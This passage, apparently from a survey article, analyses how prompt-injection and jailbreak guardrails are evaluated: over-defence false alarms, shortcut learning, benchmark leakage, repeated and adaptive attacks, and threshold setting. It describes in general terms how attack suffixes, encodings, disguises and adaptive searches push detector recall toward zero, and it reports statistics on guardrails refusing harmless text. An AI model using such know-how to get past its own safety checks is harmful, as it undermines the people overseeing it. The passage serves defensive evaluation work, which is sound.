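The three detectors with the highest recall flagged at least 94% of the harmless NotInject sentences. They also flagged around two thirds or more of the ordinary prompts, so trigger words explain only some of their false positives. ProtectAI v2 is a clearer case of over-defence, because its false positive rate rose from 14% on ordinary prompts to 24% on sentences with one trigger word and 52% on sentences with two. A third trigger word added only two points.

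Li and Liu compare ProtectAI v2's 57% accuracy on NotInject with random guessing. That baseline is too low, since a detector that never flags anything would score 100%. Their overall score averages accuracy on attacks, ordinary prompts and NotInject, so such a detector would still score 66.7%, above ProtectAI v2's 63.8%.

Content guards seem to have a milder form of the problem. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents another guardrail, IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of the NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%, and ShieldGemma flagged none of either group.

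### Training a detector to discount trigger words

Li and Liu then trained their own detector, InjecGuard, also from DeBERTa. They drew its training data from 20 public datasets. These contained few attacks hidden in formats such as CSV files, so Li and Liu generated 435 more attacks in 17 formats. The extra attacks raised recall from 70.2% to 76.0% but also raised the false positive rate on NotInject from 24.8% to 35.7%.

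To reverse this, Li and Liu developed a method they call Mitigating Over-defense for Free:

1. Train the detector in the usual way.
2. Give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token that the detector flags reveals a bias.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of the flagged tokens, and filter out any unsafe ones.
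4. Add these sentences to the training data and train a new detector from scratch.

| Training | Recall on attacks | False positive rate, ordinary prompts | False positive rate, NotInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 70.2% | 21.5% | 24.8% |
| With the 435 extra attacks | 76.0% | 18.6% | 35.7% |
| With the extra attacks and the harmless sentences, from scratch | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% |

Li and Liu had to start again from scratch, because training the existing detector further reduced its false positive rate on NotInject only to 31.9%.

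InjecGuard's average accuracy was 83.5%, which is 19.7 percentage points higher than ProtectAI v2's. The paper reports the relative gain, 30.8%. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) renamed the detector in *PIGuard*, the version published at the language-processing conference ACL, and put the gain at 30.4%.

The method doesn't require anyone to collect examples of over-defence by hand, but it can reduce recall. With 500 generated sentences, recall was 80.6% and the false positive rate on NotInject was 25.4%. With 2,000 sentences, the false positive rate fell to 7.4%, but recall fell to 71.1%.

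The NotInject result probably overstates how well InjecGuard performs, because Li and Liu used the same prompt to generate the training sentences and the NotInject sentences. On a separate collection of difficult harmless prompts, the method cut the false positive rate from 12.1% to 8.9%, a much smaller improvement than on NotInject. InjecGuard also flagged an average of 14.3% of ordinary prompts, with 4.6% on one public set and 23.9% on the other. In the example with a million requests, it would produce about 142,000 false alarms and have a precision of 0.5%.

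Shire and Kim's results are another reason to be cautious about purpose-written sentences. They added 419 harmless sentences about security to the training data of their DeBERTa detector. Its false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on 600 test sentences they had written in a similar style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on 872 security-related prompts from public collections. A smaller detector's rate on the public prompts fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, and varying the number of added sentences made no consistent difference to either detector. Shire and Kim chose the public prompts by topic, so the 31% figure does not estimate the rate on all traffic and is closer to what a security team might experience.

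### Three tests for shortcuts

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that training on labelled attacks teaches defences to react to superficial features. The team, which includes two of PIGuard's four authors, tested whether defences distrust text because it comes late in a prompt, because it contains words common in attacks, or because its topic was missing from the training data. Only the test of words common in attacks involved guardrails. The other two used Llama 3 and Mistral models trained with StruQ or SecAlign to resist injections.

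The position test put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. On MMLU, a broad set of academic questions, Llama 3 with StruQ failed to answer 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without StruQ, the rates were 0.5% and 4%. This may be partly intended, because the Llama prompt put the second question in a slot for outside data, and StruQ trains a model not to follow instructions found there. But the Mistral prompt had no such slot, and Mistral with SecAlign still failed to answer 90% of the second questions, compared with 1% of the first.

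The evidence about topics is weaker. Average accuracy on three exam benchmarks fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama 3 with StruQ, and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. However, five of the six averages reported for this test match those from the position test, so the losses may come from putting two questions in one prompt rather than from topic.

To test trigger words, Li and colleagues ran five injection detectors on the NotInject sentences that contain three trigger words, then deleted those words and ran the detectors again.

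| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | NotInject flagged | NotInject flagged, trigger words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

According to the paper's summary, a single trigger word can increase false refusals by up to 50%. Among detectors, LakeraGuard had the largest increase, at 49 points, but that figure comes from comparing ordinary prompts with different sentences that each contain three trigger words. Deleting those words reduced the increase by only 11 points. Li and Liu had found in 2024 that LakeraGuard flagged only 20% of the same sentences, so the commercial service or the testing method may have changed between the two tests.

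The deletions are better evidence because they compare each sentence with an edited version of itself. The trigger words accounted for more than half of ProtectAI v2's false alarms but made almost no difference to Deepset's detector, which flagged nearly everything with or without them. The comparison is still imperfect, because removing "ignore" from a question about ignoring a warning changes what the question means. Li and colleagues write that neutral words of similar length had no comparable effect, but they give no figures.

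### How much recall depends on surface features

Shire and Kim's simplest trained detector weighs only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so it has almost no way to tell an order from a discussion of one. It still reached an F1 of 0.966 on their main test, which shows that surface features are enough for a high score. However, it also flagged 46% of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Larger detectors may work differently, but Shire and Kim did not examine their internals.

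Li and Liu's training experiments suggest that recall depends only partly on the shortcuts that cause false alarms. Retraining InjecGuard with the harmless sentences removed almost two thirds of its false alarms on NotInject and slightly raised recall, so catching the attacks did not require those false alarms. When Li and Liu instead used an established method for discouraging shortcuts, false alarms fell by nearly as much, but recall dropped from 76.0% to 65.5%. Around ten points of recall therefore seem to have depended on the shortcuts that this method suppressed.

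Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, also report a detector with both fewer misses and fewer false alarms, mainly on test data they designed. High recall on known attacks therefore doesn't have to come from surface features, though it did for MD-Judge, which flagged safe prompts inside jailbreak templates. To tell whether it does, an evaluator has to include harmless text that resembles the attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that a detector tested only on attacks and ordinary text may appear strong while blocking realistic requests.

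### Why precision is a poor guide to misses

The case for precision gives good reasons to care about false alarms, but precision is an awkward way to measure them because it depends on how many attacks arrive. Suppose attackers cut the guardrail's recall from 0.95 to 0.45 and start sending ten times as many harmful requests. If the number of false alarms stays the same, precision rises even though the guardrail now misses more than half of the attacks.

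| Per million requests | Before | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Hits | 950 | 4,500 |
| Misses | 50 | 5,500 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,900 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 31.3% |

Precision more than triples while misses rise from 50 to 5,500. A company that watched only precision would conclude that its guardrail had improved.

A low false-alarm rate on clean traffic is not evidence that a detector misses few attacks. In Shire and Kim's tests, Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15% of the harmless security-related prompts, compared with 38% for their DeBERTa detector, but Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught only 37% of the attacks.

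The false positive rate from a test is easier to apply to a deployment than precision is, because it doesn't change with the base rate. The guardrail in the example has a false positive rate of 1% whether attacks make up half of its inputs or a thousandth of them, but its precision is 99% in the first case and 8.7% in the second. If a tester publishes recall and the false positive rate, developers can calculate precision for the base rate they expect.

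A detector's false-alarm rate varies with the kind of harmless text it is given. Shire and Kim's word-based detector flagged 25% of harmless legal texts, 1.2% of financial ones and no medical ones. Their DeBERTa detector flagged 37% of the security-related prompts from one public chat collection and 5% of those from another.

A company can largely avoid this problem by measuring the false positive rate on its own traffic, and when attacks are rare it hardly needs labels to do so. The guardrail in the example flags 1.09% of all requests, which is close to its false positive rate of 1%. If the false positive rate is near 0.1%, about half of the flagged requests are real attacks, so someone has to read the flagged requests and remove the attacks from the count. The sample must also be large. Even with no false alarms, it takes about 3,000 harmless requests to show with 95% confidence that the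 rate is below 0.1%, and NotInject has 339.

Recall can't be measured this way. In the example, the 50 missed requests are among 989,060 that the guardrail passed, so a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 on average to find one. The missed requests would also be attacks that people happened to send before anyone had set out to defeat this particular guardrail.

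## The case against trusting any fixed set of attacks

Most evaluators measure recall under attack using published lists of attacks, which the guardrail's developers can also read and train on. Critics argue that high recall on such a list mainly shows that the guardrail was trained on those attacks, and is poor evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who keeps trying until something works.

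### One attempt and many

An ordinary recall figure counts each attempt separately, but an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt gets past the guardrail with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A guardrail with a recall under attack of 0.90 misses an attack with probability 0.10. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 84 of them has a 1 − 0.90^84 chance of succeeding at least once, which is over 99.9%.

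| Recall per attempt | Success within 10 attempts | Within 84 | Within 1,000 | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 57% | over 99.9% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1% | 8% | 63% | 693 |

Cutting a guardrail's miss rate to a tenth means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. This helps, but a program can send 693 requests in minutes.

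Attempts on the same request are rarely independent. Many guardrails always give the same verdict on the same text, so repeating a failed attempt word for word achieves nothing. Different attacks can also fail for the same reason. Suppose one request in ten gets past the guardrail with every attack and the other nine never do. The average miss rate is 10%, but 84 attempts on each request still get only 10% of the requests through. When some requests get through more easily than others, putting the average p into the formula tends to overstate the attacker's success.

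Dependence between attacks can also help the attacker. Ten attacks that each work on a different tenth of the requests have an average miss rate of 10% too, but together they get every request through in ten attempts, while the formula predicts 65%. An attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than the formula predicts, because p rises from one attempt to the next. Llama Guard 3 8B roughly matched the formula. It missed 10% of templated requests on average, and every request got through when the attacker could try 84 templates.

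Worst-case recall takes account of these differences. It is the share of harmful requests that the guardrail flags under every attack in a set, so one successful attack is enough to count a request as missed. If an evaluator tries five attacks on each of four requests, two guardrails that each miss 4 of the 20 attempts can have different worst-case recall, depending on how many requests the misses are spread across.

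| | Attempts missed on each of the four requests | Average recall | Worst-case recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail A | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Guardrail B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0 |

Adding an attack to the set can lower worst-case recall but never raise it. Worst-case recall on a fixed set is therefore an upper limit on the guardrail's recall, on the same requests, against someone who has those attacks and others. It means little unless the evaluator also reports the number of attacks and, as with ordinary recall, the false positive rate.

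An attacker who must use the same attack on every request still gains a lot from choosing which one. In Kanwat's tests, picking the strongest of 52 attacks afterwards raised the bypass rate for Shieldstral from 71.7% to 99.2%.

An application can limit the number of attempts. If it suspends an account after five flagged requests, an attacker with a p of 0.01 has about a 5% chance of getting through before the suspension, but can open new accounts to try again. The limit is less effective when the guardrail's weights are public, because attackers can test as many attacks as they like on their own copy before sending one.

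### One detector, two test sets

A recall figure also depends on who collected the attacks. Mozilla.ai's documentation page on Meta's injection detector, *Prompt Guard 2*, lists a recall of 0.973 on one public set, Gandalf, and an F1 of 0.235 on another, deepset. Gandalf consists of attempts to get a password out of a chatbot. The deepset collection mixes direct injections with harmless prompts, according to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how injection detectors handle unfamiliar attacks.

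An F1 score restricts what the recall can have been. Solving the formula for F1 gives:

recall = F1 × precision ÷ (2 × precision − F1)

The result falls as precision rises, so recall is lowest when precision is 1:

lowest possible recall = 0.235 ÷ (2 − 0.235) = 0.133

For example, 8 hits, 52 misses and no false alarms would produce exactly the F1 that Mozilla.ai reports.

The true recall could be higher if the detector raised many false alarms. A recall of 0.5 would require a precision of about 0.15, or more than five false alarms for every attack it caught. That seems unlikely, since Mozilla.ai found a false positive rate of only 3.2% even on NotInject. At that rate, recall would be about 0.14 on a set that was half attacks.

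Part of the gap may come from different definitions of an attack. Meta focused this version of the detector on explicit attacks, while the people who labelled deepset may have included milder attempts to redirect a model. Mozilla.ai does not specify which versions of the datasets it used, and the Gandalf figure could come from as few as 112 attacks, with 3 misses. Still, a developer who saw only the Gandalf result would expect the detector to catch nearly everything, when it probably missed most of the attacks in deepset.

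*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect of unfamiliar test data more systematically. Fomin trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from the internal values of a language model, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. A classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 on the usual test, which holds back some prompts from every dataset. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin instead held back one whole dataset at a time. At that level, a randomly chosen attack scored below a randomly chosen harmless prompt about 9% of the time, up from 0.4%.

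AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models. One reason is that many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can do well by recognising the source. It might learn, for example, that anything laid out like an office email is harmless. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a gap of 12.5 points remained when Fomin counted only datasets with a real mixture of attacks and harmless prompts.

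These were experimental classifiers with access to a model's internals, so released guardrails may lose more or less than this. Shire and Kim found that their two types of detector failed in opposite ways when they moved to text from medicine, law, finance and programming. They concluded that robustness to a change of domain is not a single property.

### Attacks the guardrail has already seen

HiveTraceGuard-Pro's recall of 0.999 on Russian injections (4 misses in 4,417 attacks) is hard to interpret because some of the attacks were in its training data. Oblakov and colleagues checked each test item for word sequences shared with 736,803 texts from the training corpus. At least 27.1% of the Russian injection set, or about 1,200 items, overlapped, and 200 of these were substantive word-for-word matches. The team had taken training data from the repository behind the test set.

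Removing the overlapping items and recalculating recall changes the result by less than 0.001. The change is small because the guardrail missed only 4 items, and even if all 4 are among the remaining 3,220, recall is still 0.9988. But the remaining attacks came from the same repository as the ones the guardrail had trained on and may closely resemble them. Oblakov and colleagues therefore advise readers not to treat the 0.999 as an independent estimate of how well the guardrail generalises.

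The scan also cannot match a text with its translation. The English injection set is a translation of the same attacks, yet the scan found an overlap of only 0.07%. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's recall on that set was 0.88, with about 530 misses compared with 4 on the Russian set. Memorised Russian text might explain the difference, but so might the translation. Qwen3Guard 0.6B, from another developer, also did 16 points better on the Russian version.

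The S-Eval attack set allows a comparison of seen and unseen attacks within one language. About 10% of it overlapped with the training data, all in one category of jailbreaks whose wording appears there verbatim. Recall was 0.996 in that category and 0.784 on the other 9,000 items. That category may also have been easier to detect, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap.

One of the team's tests uses Russian requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout. The team had mistakenly trained an early version of the guardrail on nearly the same disguise, but with different substitutions for a handful of letters, and it missed 67.5% of the harmful requests in the test. After the team made the two versions of the disguise match and rebalanced the training data, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. Several things changed between the two builds, so the letters may not account for the whole improvement.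 Even so, testing the early build only on the disguise it had trained on would probably not have revealed a serious weakness.

Oblakov and colleagues could audit only their own training data. The other 34 guardrails in their comparison may have had similar advantages on some of the tests, and nobody outside the companies that trained them can easily check.

### Newly written attacks

Writing new prompts avoids exact overlap with published ones. Young's November 2025 evaluation included 145 new, unpublished prompts, many of which present a harmful aim in the language of business or research. For the nine guardrails for which Young lists the change, accuracy was 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts.

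Accuracy is misleading here because the public prompts include 500 harmless ones and the new prompts include only 10. A guardrail that seldom flags anything gets most harmless prompts right, so its accuracy will drop on the new set even if its recall stays the same.

Young does not give recall separately for the two sets, but the published totals limit it to a narrow range for each guardrail. Qwen3Guard-8B, for example, judged 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Only 10 of the new prompts were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, a recall of 29% to 36%.

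| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard-7B, a guardrail from Allen AI, caught a much smaller share of the new attacks. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its recall was about a fifth on both sets, so the difference in the share of harmless prompts between the sets can explain the whole fall.

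Young recommends judging guardrails primarily by their ability to generalise and singles out Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for having the smallest gap. But a guardrail can have a small gap because it is equally poor on both sets of prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones. Recall on the new prompts is a more useful measure than the gap, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B still does comparatively well on it.

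Young acknowledges that the gap does not prove leakage, and wrote the new prompts with some idea of which styles would work. Some labels are also debatable. One prompt asks for a late refund because of a death in the family, and a content guard could reasonably pass it. With only 145 prompts, the accuracy figures have a margin of error of about 8 points. That is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard-8B's drop, but it is larger than the gap for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B.

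### Attackers who adapt

Young's prompts were new to the guardrails, but Young did not revise them after seeing the verdicts, as an adaptive attacker would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks, using automated attacks tuned to each defence and a public competition with more than 500 participants.

Only four of the twelve defences are guardrails. The others change the main model's instructions or training, or run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

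| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions for the main model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Extra instructions for the main model | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training the main model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training the main model on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | over 90% |
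| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero when they were first published. On a benchmark's fixed attacks, the rates were as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% for MetaSecAlign. These rates were not necessarily wrong, because the defences did work against the attacks their developers tested, but nobody had adapted those attacks to the defences.

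An attack counted as a success only if it evaded the detector and the main model carried out the attacker's task, so each detector's miss rate was at least as high as the attack success rate. PIGuard's worst-case recall in this test was therefore at most 29%, and the other three detectors' was below 10%. PIGuard's developers had measured a recall of 77% on two public sets of attacks, when it was still called InjecGuard. The test sets differ, so adaptation may not account for all of this large drop.

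PIGuard's relative success shows that adaptive tests can still reveal differences between detectors. But Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing their rates too closely, because the benchmarks and attacks varied by defence. They also assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power, and their automated attack on the detectors received each detector's score and verdict after every attempt. An outsider attacking a private service that returns only a refusal would have less information to work with.

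People still did better than the automated search. The competition's entrants collectively succeeded in every one of a selected group of scenarios, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But the entrants' result combines the successes of a large group, so it doesn't show what one person could do.

Nasr and colleagues want evaluators to assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and has large resources for defeating it. They ask developers to try to break their own defences by hand before publishing, and to release code and simple interfaces so that others can try too. They recommend that companies have their defences tested by skilled people who are given full details of how they work. They also warn against scoring the results with an automated judge alone, since an attack can fool the judge too. They checked their own successful attacks by hand.

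Passing such a test still doesn't prove that a defense is robust, because an evaluation can only, in their words, "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They also don't want their own attacks to become the next standard list, because a developer could then train a defense against those attacks without making it safer against others. Kanwat's training of Shieldstral against one family of attacks had a similar limit, since a search guided by the trained guardrail's score still got 47 of 50 items past it.

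Fixed sets have advantages that adaptive tests lack. A developer can run the same list on every new version to see whether an old weakness has returned, or on several guardrails to compare them on equal terms. An adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill, so a poor attempt can make a weak guardrail look strong. Many real attackers also reuse familiar methods, and Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attempts. Failing a fixed list is good evidence of a weakness, because any attacker can use the same list, but passing it is much weaker evidence of safety.

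### Vassilev's impossibility argument

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) goes further and argues that no amount of testing can produce a safe guardrail, because some prompt will always get through. It presents this as a mathematical result. Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. The paper adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement.

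The main version of the proof assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the policy blocks infinitely many prompts. Vassilev argues that this holds because someone can always lengthen an unacceptable prompt by adding harmless text before or after it. The proof treats a guardrail as a checker that confirms a statement only if it is true and has a proof the checker can verify.

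The proof follows a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Choose a large number n and consider the following statement about a blocked prompt: every program that outputs this prompt is more than n bits long.
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, the statement must be true of some of them.
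3. Now write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement. This program has to contain the number n, but that takes little space. One million, for example, takes only 20 binary digits. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
4. If the program ever output a prompt, a short program would have produced a prompt that no short program can produce. The search therefore never succeeds, and the checker can never confirm the statement for any prompt, even where it is true.

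Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from these steps. The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of computer programs, and a guardrail can recognise a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing the shortest program that prints that request. The prompts in the proof are also, by definition, ones that the policy blocks.

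A program that flags every input is also a counterexample, because it is a finite guardrail and no prompt evades it. A valid theorem would at least have to require that the guardrail pass some harmless requests, and the proof contains no such requirement.

Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the ones to block exists in principle. Nobody could write or test that list because, as Vassilev points out, there are not enough resources on Earth to go through all the strings that fit. This is a good reason not to expect complete testing, though it doesn't show that complete testing is impossible in principle.

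The conclusion may well be true even though the proof does not establish it. Vassilev also argues informally that guardrails apply a finite set of rules to language, which offers practically limitless ways to disguise a request. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, which fits this argument but does not prove that every possible defence would fail.

But even a valid proof that an evading prompt exists would not show how hard it is to find. An encrypted file has a key, but the file is still secure if finding the key would take longer than anyone can spend. If one attempt in a billion got past a guardrail, an attacker making independent attempts would need about 693 million of them for an even chance of success. Vassilev accepts this point, noting that the proof gives attackers no method for finding such a prompt. In NIST's announcement of the paper, he describes the aim as making new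 exploits take more resources to find than attackers have. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack gets through.

On this view, the most useful result of a test would be how much time, computing power and skill an attacker needed. There is little evidence on this. Nasr and colleagues chose to study whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, though they reject the comparison with encryption for any defence that can be broken with a day of computing on ordinary hardware.

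## Where to set the threshold between missed attacks and false alarms

Two companies can agree on every measurement of a guardrail and still choose different thresholds, because they disagree about how many false alarms they should accept to catch an attack. This is the first disagreement between the case for recall and the case for precision. Once a company has chosen a number, it can work out the threshold with a short calculation.

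### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that a correct verdict costs nothing. Flagging the request has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and passing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

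If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should block any request whose probability of being harmful is above 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 0.01. At exactly that threshold, blocking and passing are equally bad. For 100 requests that each have a 1% chance of being harmful, on average, blocking them all produces 99 false alarms and passing them all produces one miss. Most of the requests the company blocks may therefore be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that rationally declines a large card payment even though the payment is probably genuine.

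The rule needs a calibrated score, meaning that 10% of the requests scoring 0.1 are harmful, 20% of those scoring 0.2, and so on. As *To do or not to do* (2021) points out, a score that only ranks requests correctly is not enough. Even a calibrated score is only right for one base rate. If a guardrail's scores are calibrated on test data that is half harmful, they will be far too high for traffic in which harmful requests are rare. Elkan shows how to correct for this, provided that the proportion of harmful requests has changed but the kinds of requests have not. The last two columns below apply the correction.

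| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag above this probability of harm | Score threshold if 1 request in 100 is harmful | Score threshold if 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.917 | 0.991 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.910 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.500 |

When one request in a thousand is harmful, the default threshold of 0.5 is right for this guardrail only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

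Real guardrails are often poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that under jailbreak attacks their scores were generally less reliable for prompts than for responses. A developer can avoid relying on calibration by measuring recall and the false positive rate at several thresholds and comparing the total cost of each:

total cost = harmful requests × (1 − recall) × C_FN + harmless requests × false positive rate × C_FP

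*PromptShield* reports results for Meta's first Prompt Guard at two thresholds. Moving from the default threshold to a stricter one cut the model's false positive rate from 2.9% to 1% and its recall from 22.8% to 12.8%. The table compares the two thresholds on a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and counts each missed attack as equal to 99 false alarms.

| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
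|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1,000 | 0 | 99,000 |
| Default threshold | 772 | about 29,100 | about 105,500 |
| Stricter threshold | 872 | about 10,000 | about 96,300 |

Using the detector at its default threshold is worse than using no detector, while using it at the stricter threshold is slightly better than using none. If a missed attack did more harm than about 190 false alarms, the default threshold would be better than the stricter one.

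### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Plotting recall against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from flagging nothing to flagging everything. AUROC, the area under this curve, is the average recall across all false positive rates from 0% to 100%.

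AUROC averages recall over all false positive rates, most of which are too high for a company that can tolerate only 1%. Rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the area, so a detector could catch no attacks at those rates and still have an AUROC of 0.99. Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* reports that the first version of Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.987 but a recall of only 21.2% at a false positive rate of 1%. The larger model of the second version had an AUROC of 0.998 and a recall of 97.5% at the same rate.

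AUROC can even rank detectors in the wrong order for a given false positive rate. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors that read an LLM's internal values, along with a simple filter that flags text to which an LLM assigns low probability, against twelve families of jailbreak. On Llama 2, a detector called MTK had a mean AUROC of 0.935, while the filter's was 0.574, not much better than chance. Yet at a 1% false positive rate, the filter caught 17.1% of jailbreaks and MTK caught 12.5%. At 5%, MTK caught 57.0% and the filter 25.2%.

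Guardrails can be compared by their recall at a fixed false positive rate. Those who worry about false alarms set the highest acceptable rate, and those who worry about misses then choose the guardrail with the highest recall within that limit. This rules out a guardrail that flags everything, and unlike F1, the measure doesn't depend on the share of harmful items in the test set. *SearchInject* (2026), which screens web pages for injections, chose its threshold this way. It allowed at most 0.5% of clean pages to be held back and obtained a recall of 0.804 on the data used to choose the threshold. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) instead caps the share of missed attacks and then passes as much harmless traffic as possible, which suits an application where a single miss could be disastrous.

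One of the thresholds in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) maximises recall minus the false positive rate, which gives a percentage point of each equal weight. If one request in a thousand is harmful, missing it therefore counts as much as 999 false alarms.

A threshold set for a given false positive rate may not keep that rate on harmless requests unlike those used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds so that 5% of a sample of 200 curated harmless instructions would score above them. On prompts from real users, MTK's false positive rate was then between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the LLM. Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought the rate back to about 5% but lowered recall. A simple classifier using Llama 2's internal values caught 95.4% of attacks on average with the first threshold and 70.5% with the second. The first threshold caught more attacks partly because it was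 low enough to flag more than 5% of harmless real prompts.

Recall at a given false positive rate also depends on the attacks used in the test. At a false positive rate of 1%, Meta first reported a recall of 71% for Prompt Guard and later 21.2%. The PromptShield paper reports 12.8%, but it counts only Prompt Guard's injection label, not its jailbreak label.

### When an attack moves the scores

A developer usually sets the threshold using requests without injections. An attack leaves the false positive rate unchanged but lowers the scores of harmful requests, so recall falls below the level the developer chose.

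Tehabsim and colleagues measured recall at the same threshold on 850 harmful requests with and without a published attack suffix. On Llama 2, MTK's recall fell from 93.5% without the suffix to 11.2% with it, although AUROC fell only from 0.979 to 0.940. On Llama 3, recall fell from 96.9% to 0.7%.

Lowering the threshold helps if the attacked requests still score higher than nearly all harmless ones. In a related test of the same attack on Llama 2, a slightly lower threshold raised recall from 11.4% to 100% and the false positive rate only from 5.4% to 7.6%. If one request in a thousand were an attack of this kind, the change would be worthwhile whenever a missed attack did more harm than about 25 false alarms. Recall probably jumped so abruptly because all 500 prompts in that test contained the same underlying request and therefore had similar scores. Lowering the threshold also helped in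 *Reflex-Guard*, which recovered the structured requests by moving it from 0.25 to 0.03.

It is harder to choose a threshold for Kanwat's imitation attack on Shieldstral. The attack cut the median score from 0.986 to 0.016, and 84% of attacked requests got through even at a threshold of 0.1. A threshold of 0.01 would flag more than half of the attacked requests, but it is practical only if few harmless requests also score above 0.01.

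No threshold can separate attacked requests from harmless ones once an attack has pushed their scores into the same range. On Llama 3, the HiddenDetect detector had an AUROC of 0.09 for the suffix attack, so a harmless request outscored an attacked one about 91% of the time. Catching even half of the attacks would have meant flagging at least 82% of harmless requests, because a lower false alarm rate at that recall would require an AUROC above 0.09.

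The developer then needs a different signal. The filter for improbable text, which did poorly on average, caught all of these attacks on Llama 3 at a false positive rate of 1%. Changing the input can also work. *Reflex-Guard* caught only 7% of harmful prompts written in Base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits. It caught all 100 of them after software had decoded the text.

An evaluator can find out which case applies by setting the threshold on harmless traffic and then measuring recall on both plain and attacked requests. If recall under attack stays low at every false positive rate the company can accept, there is no point in moving the threshold.

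### Telling skill from suspicion

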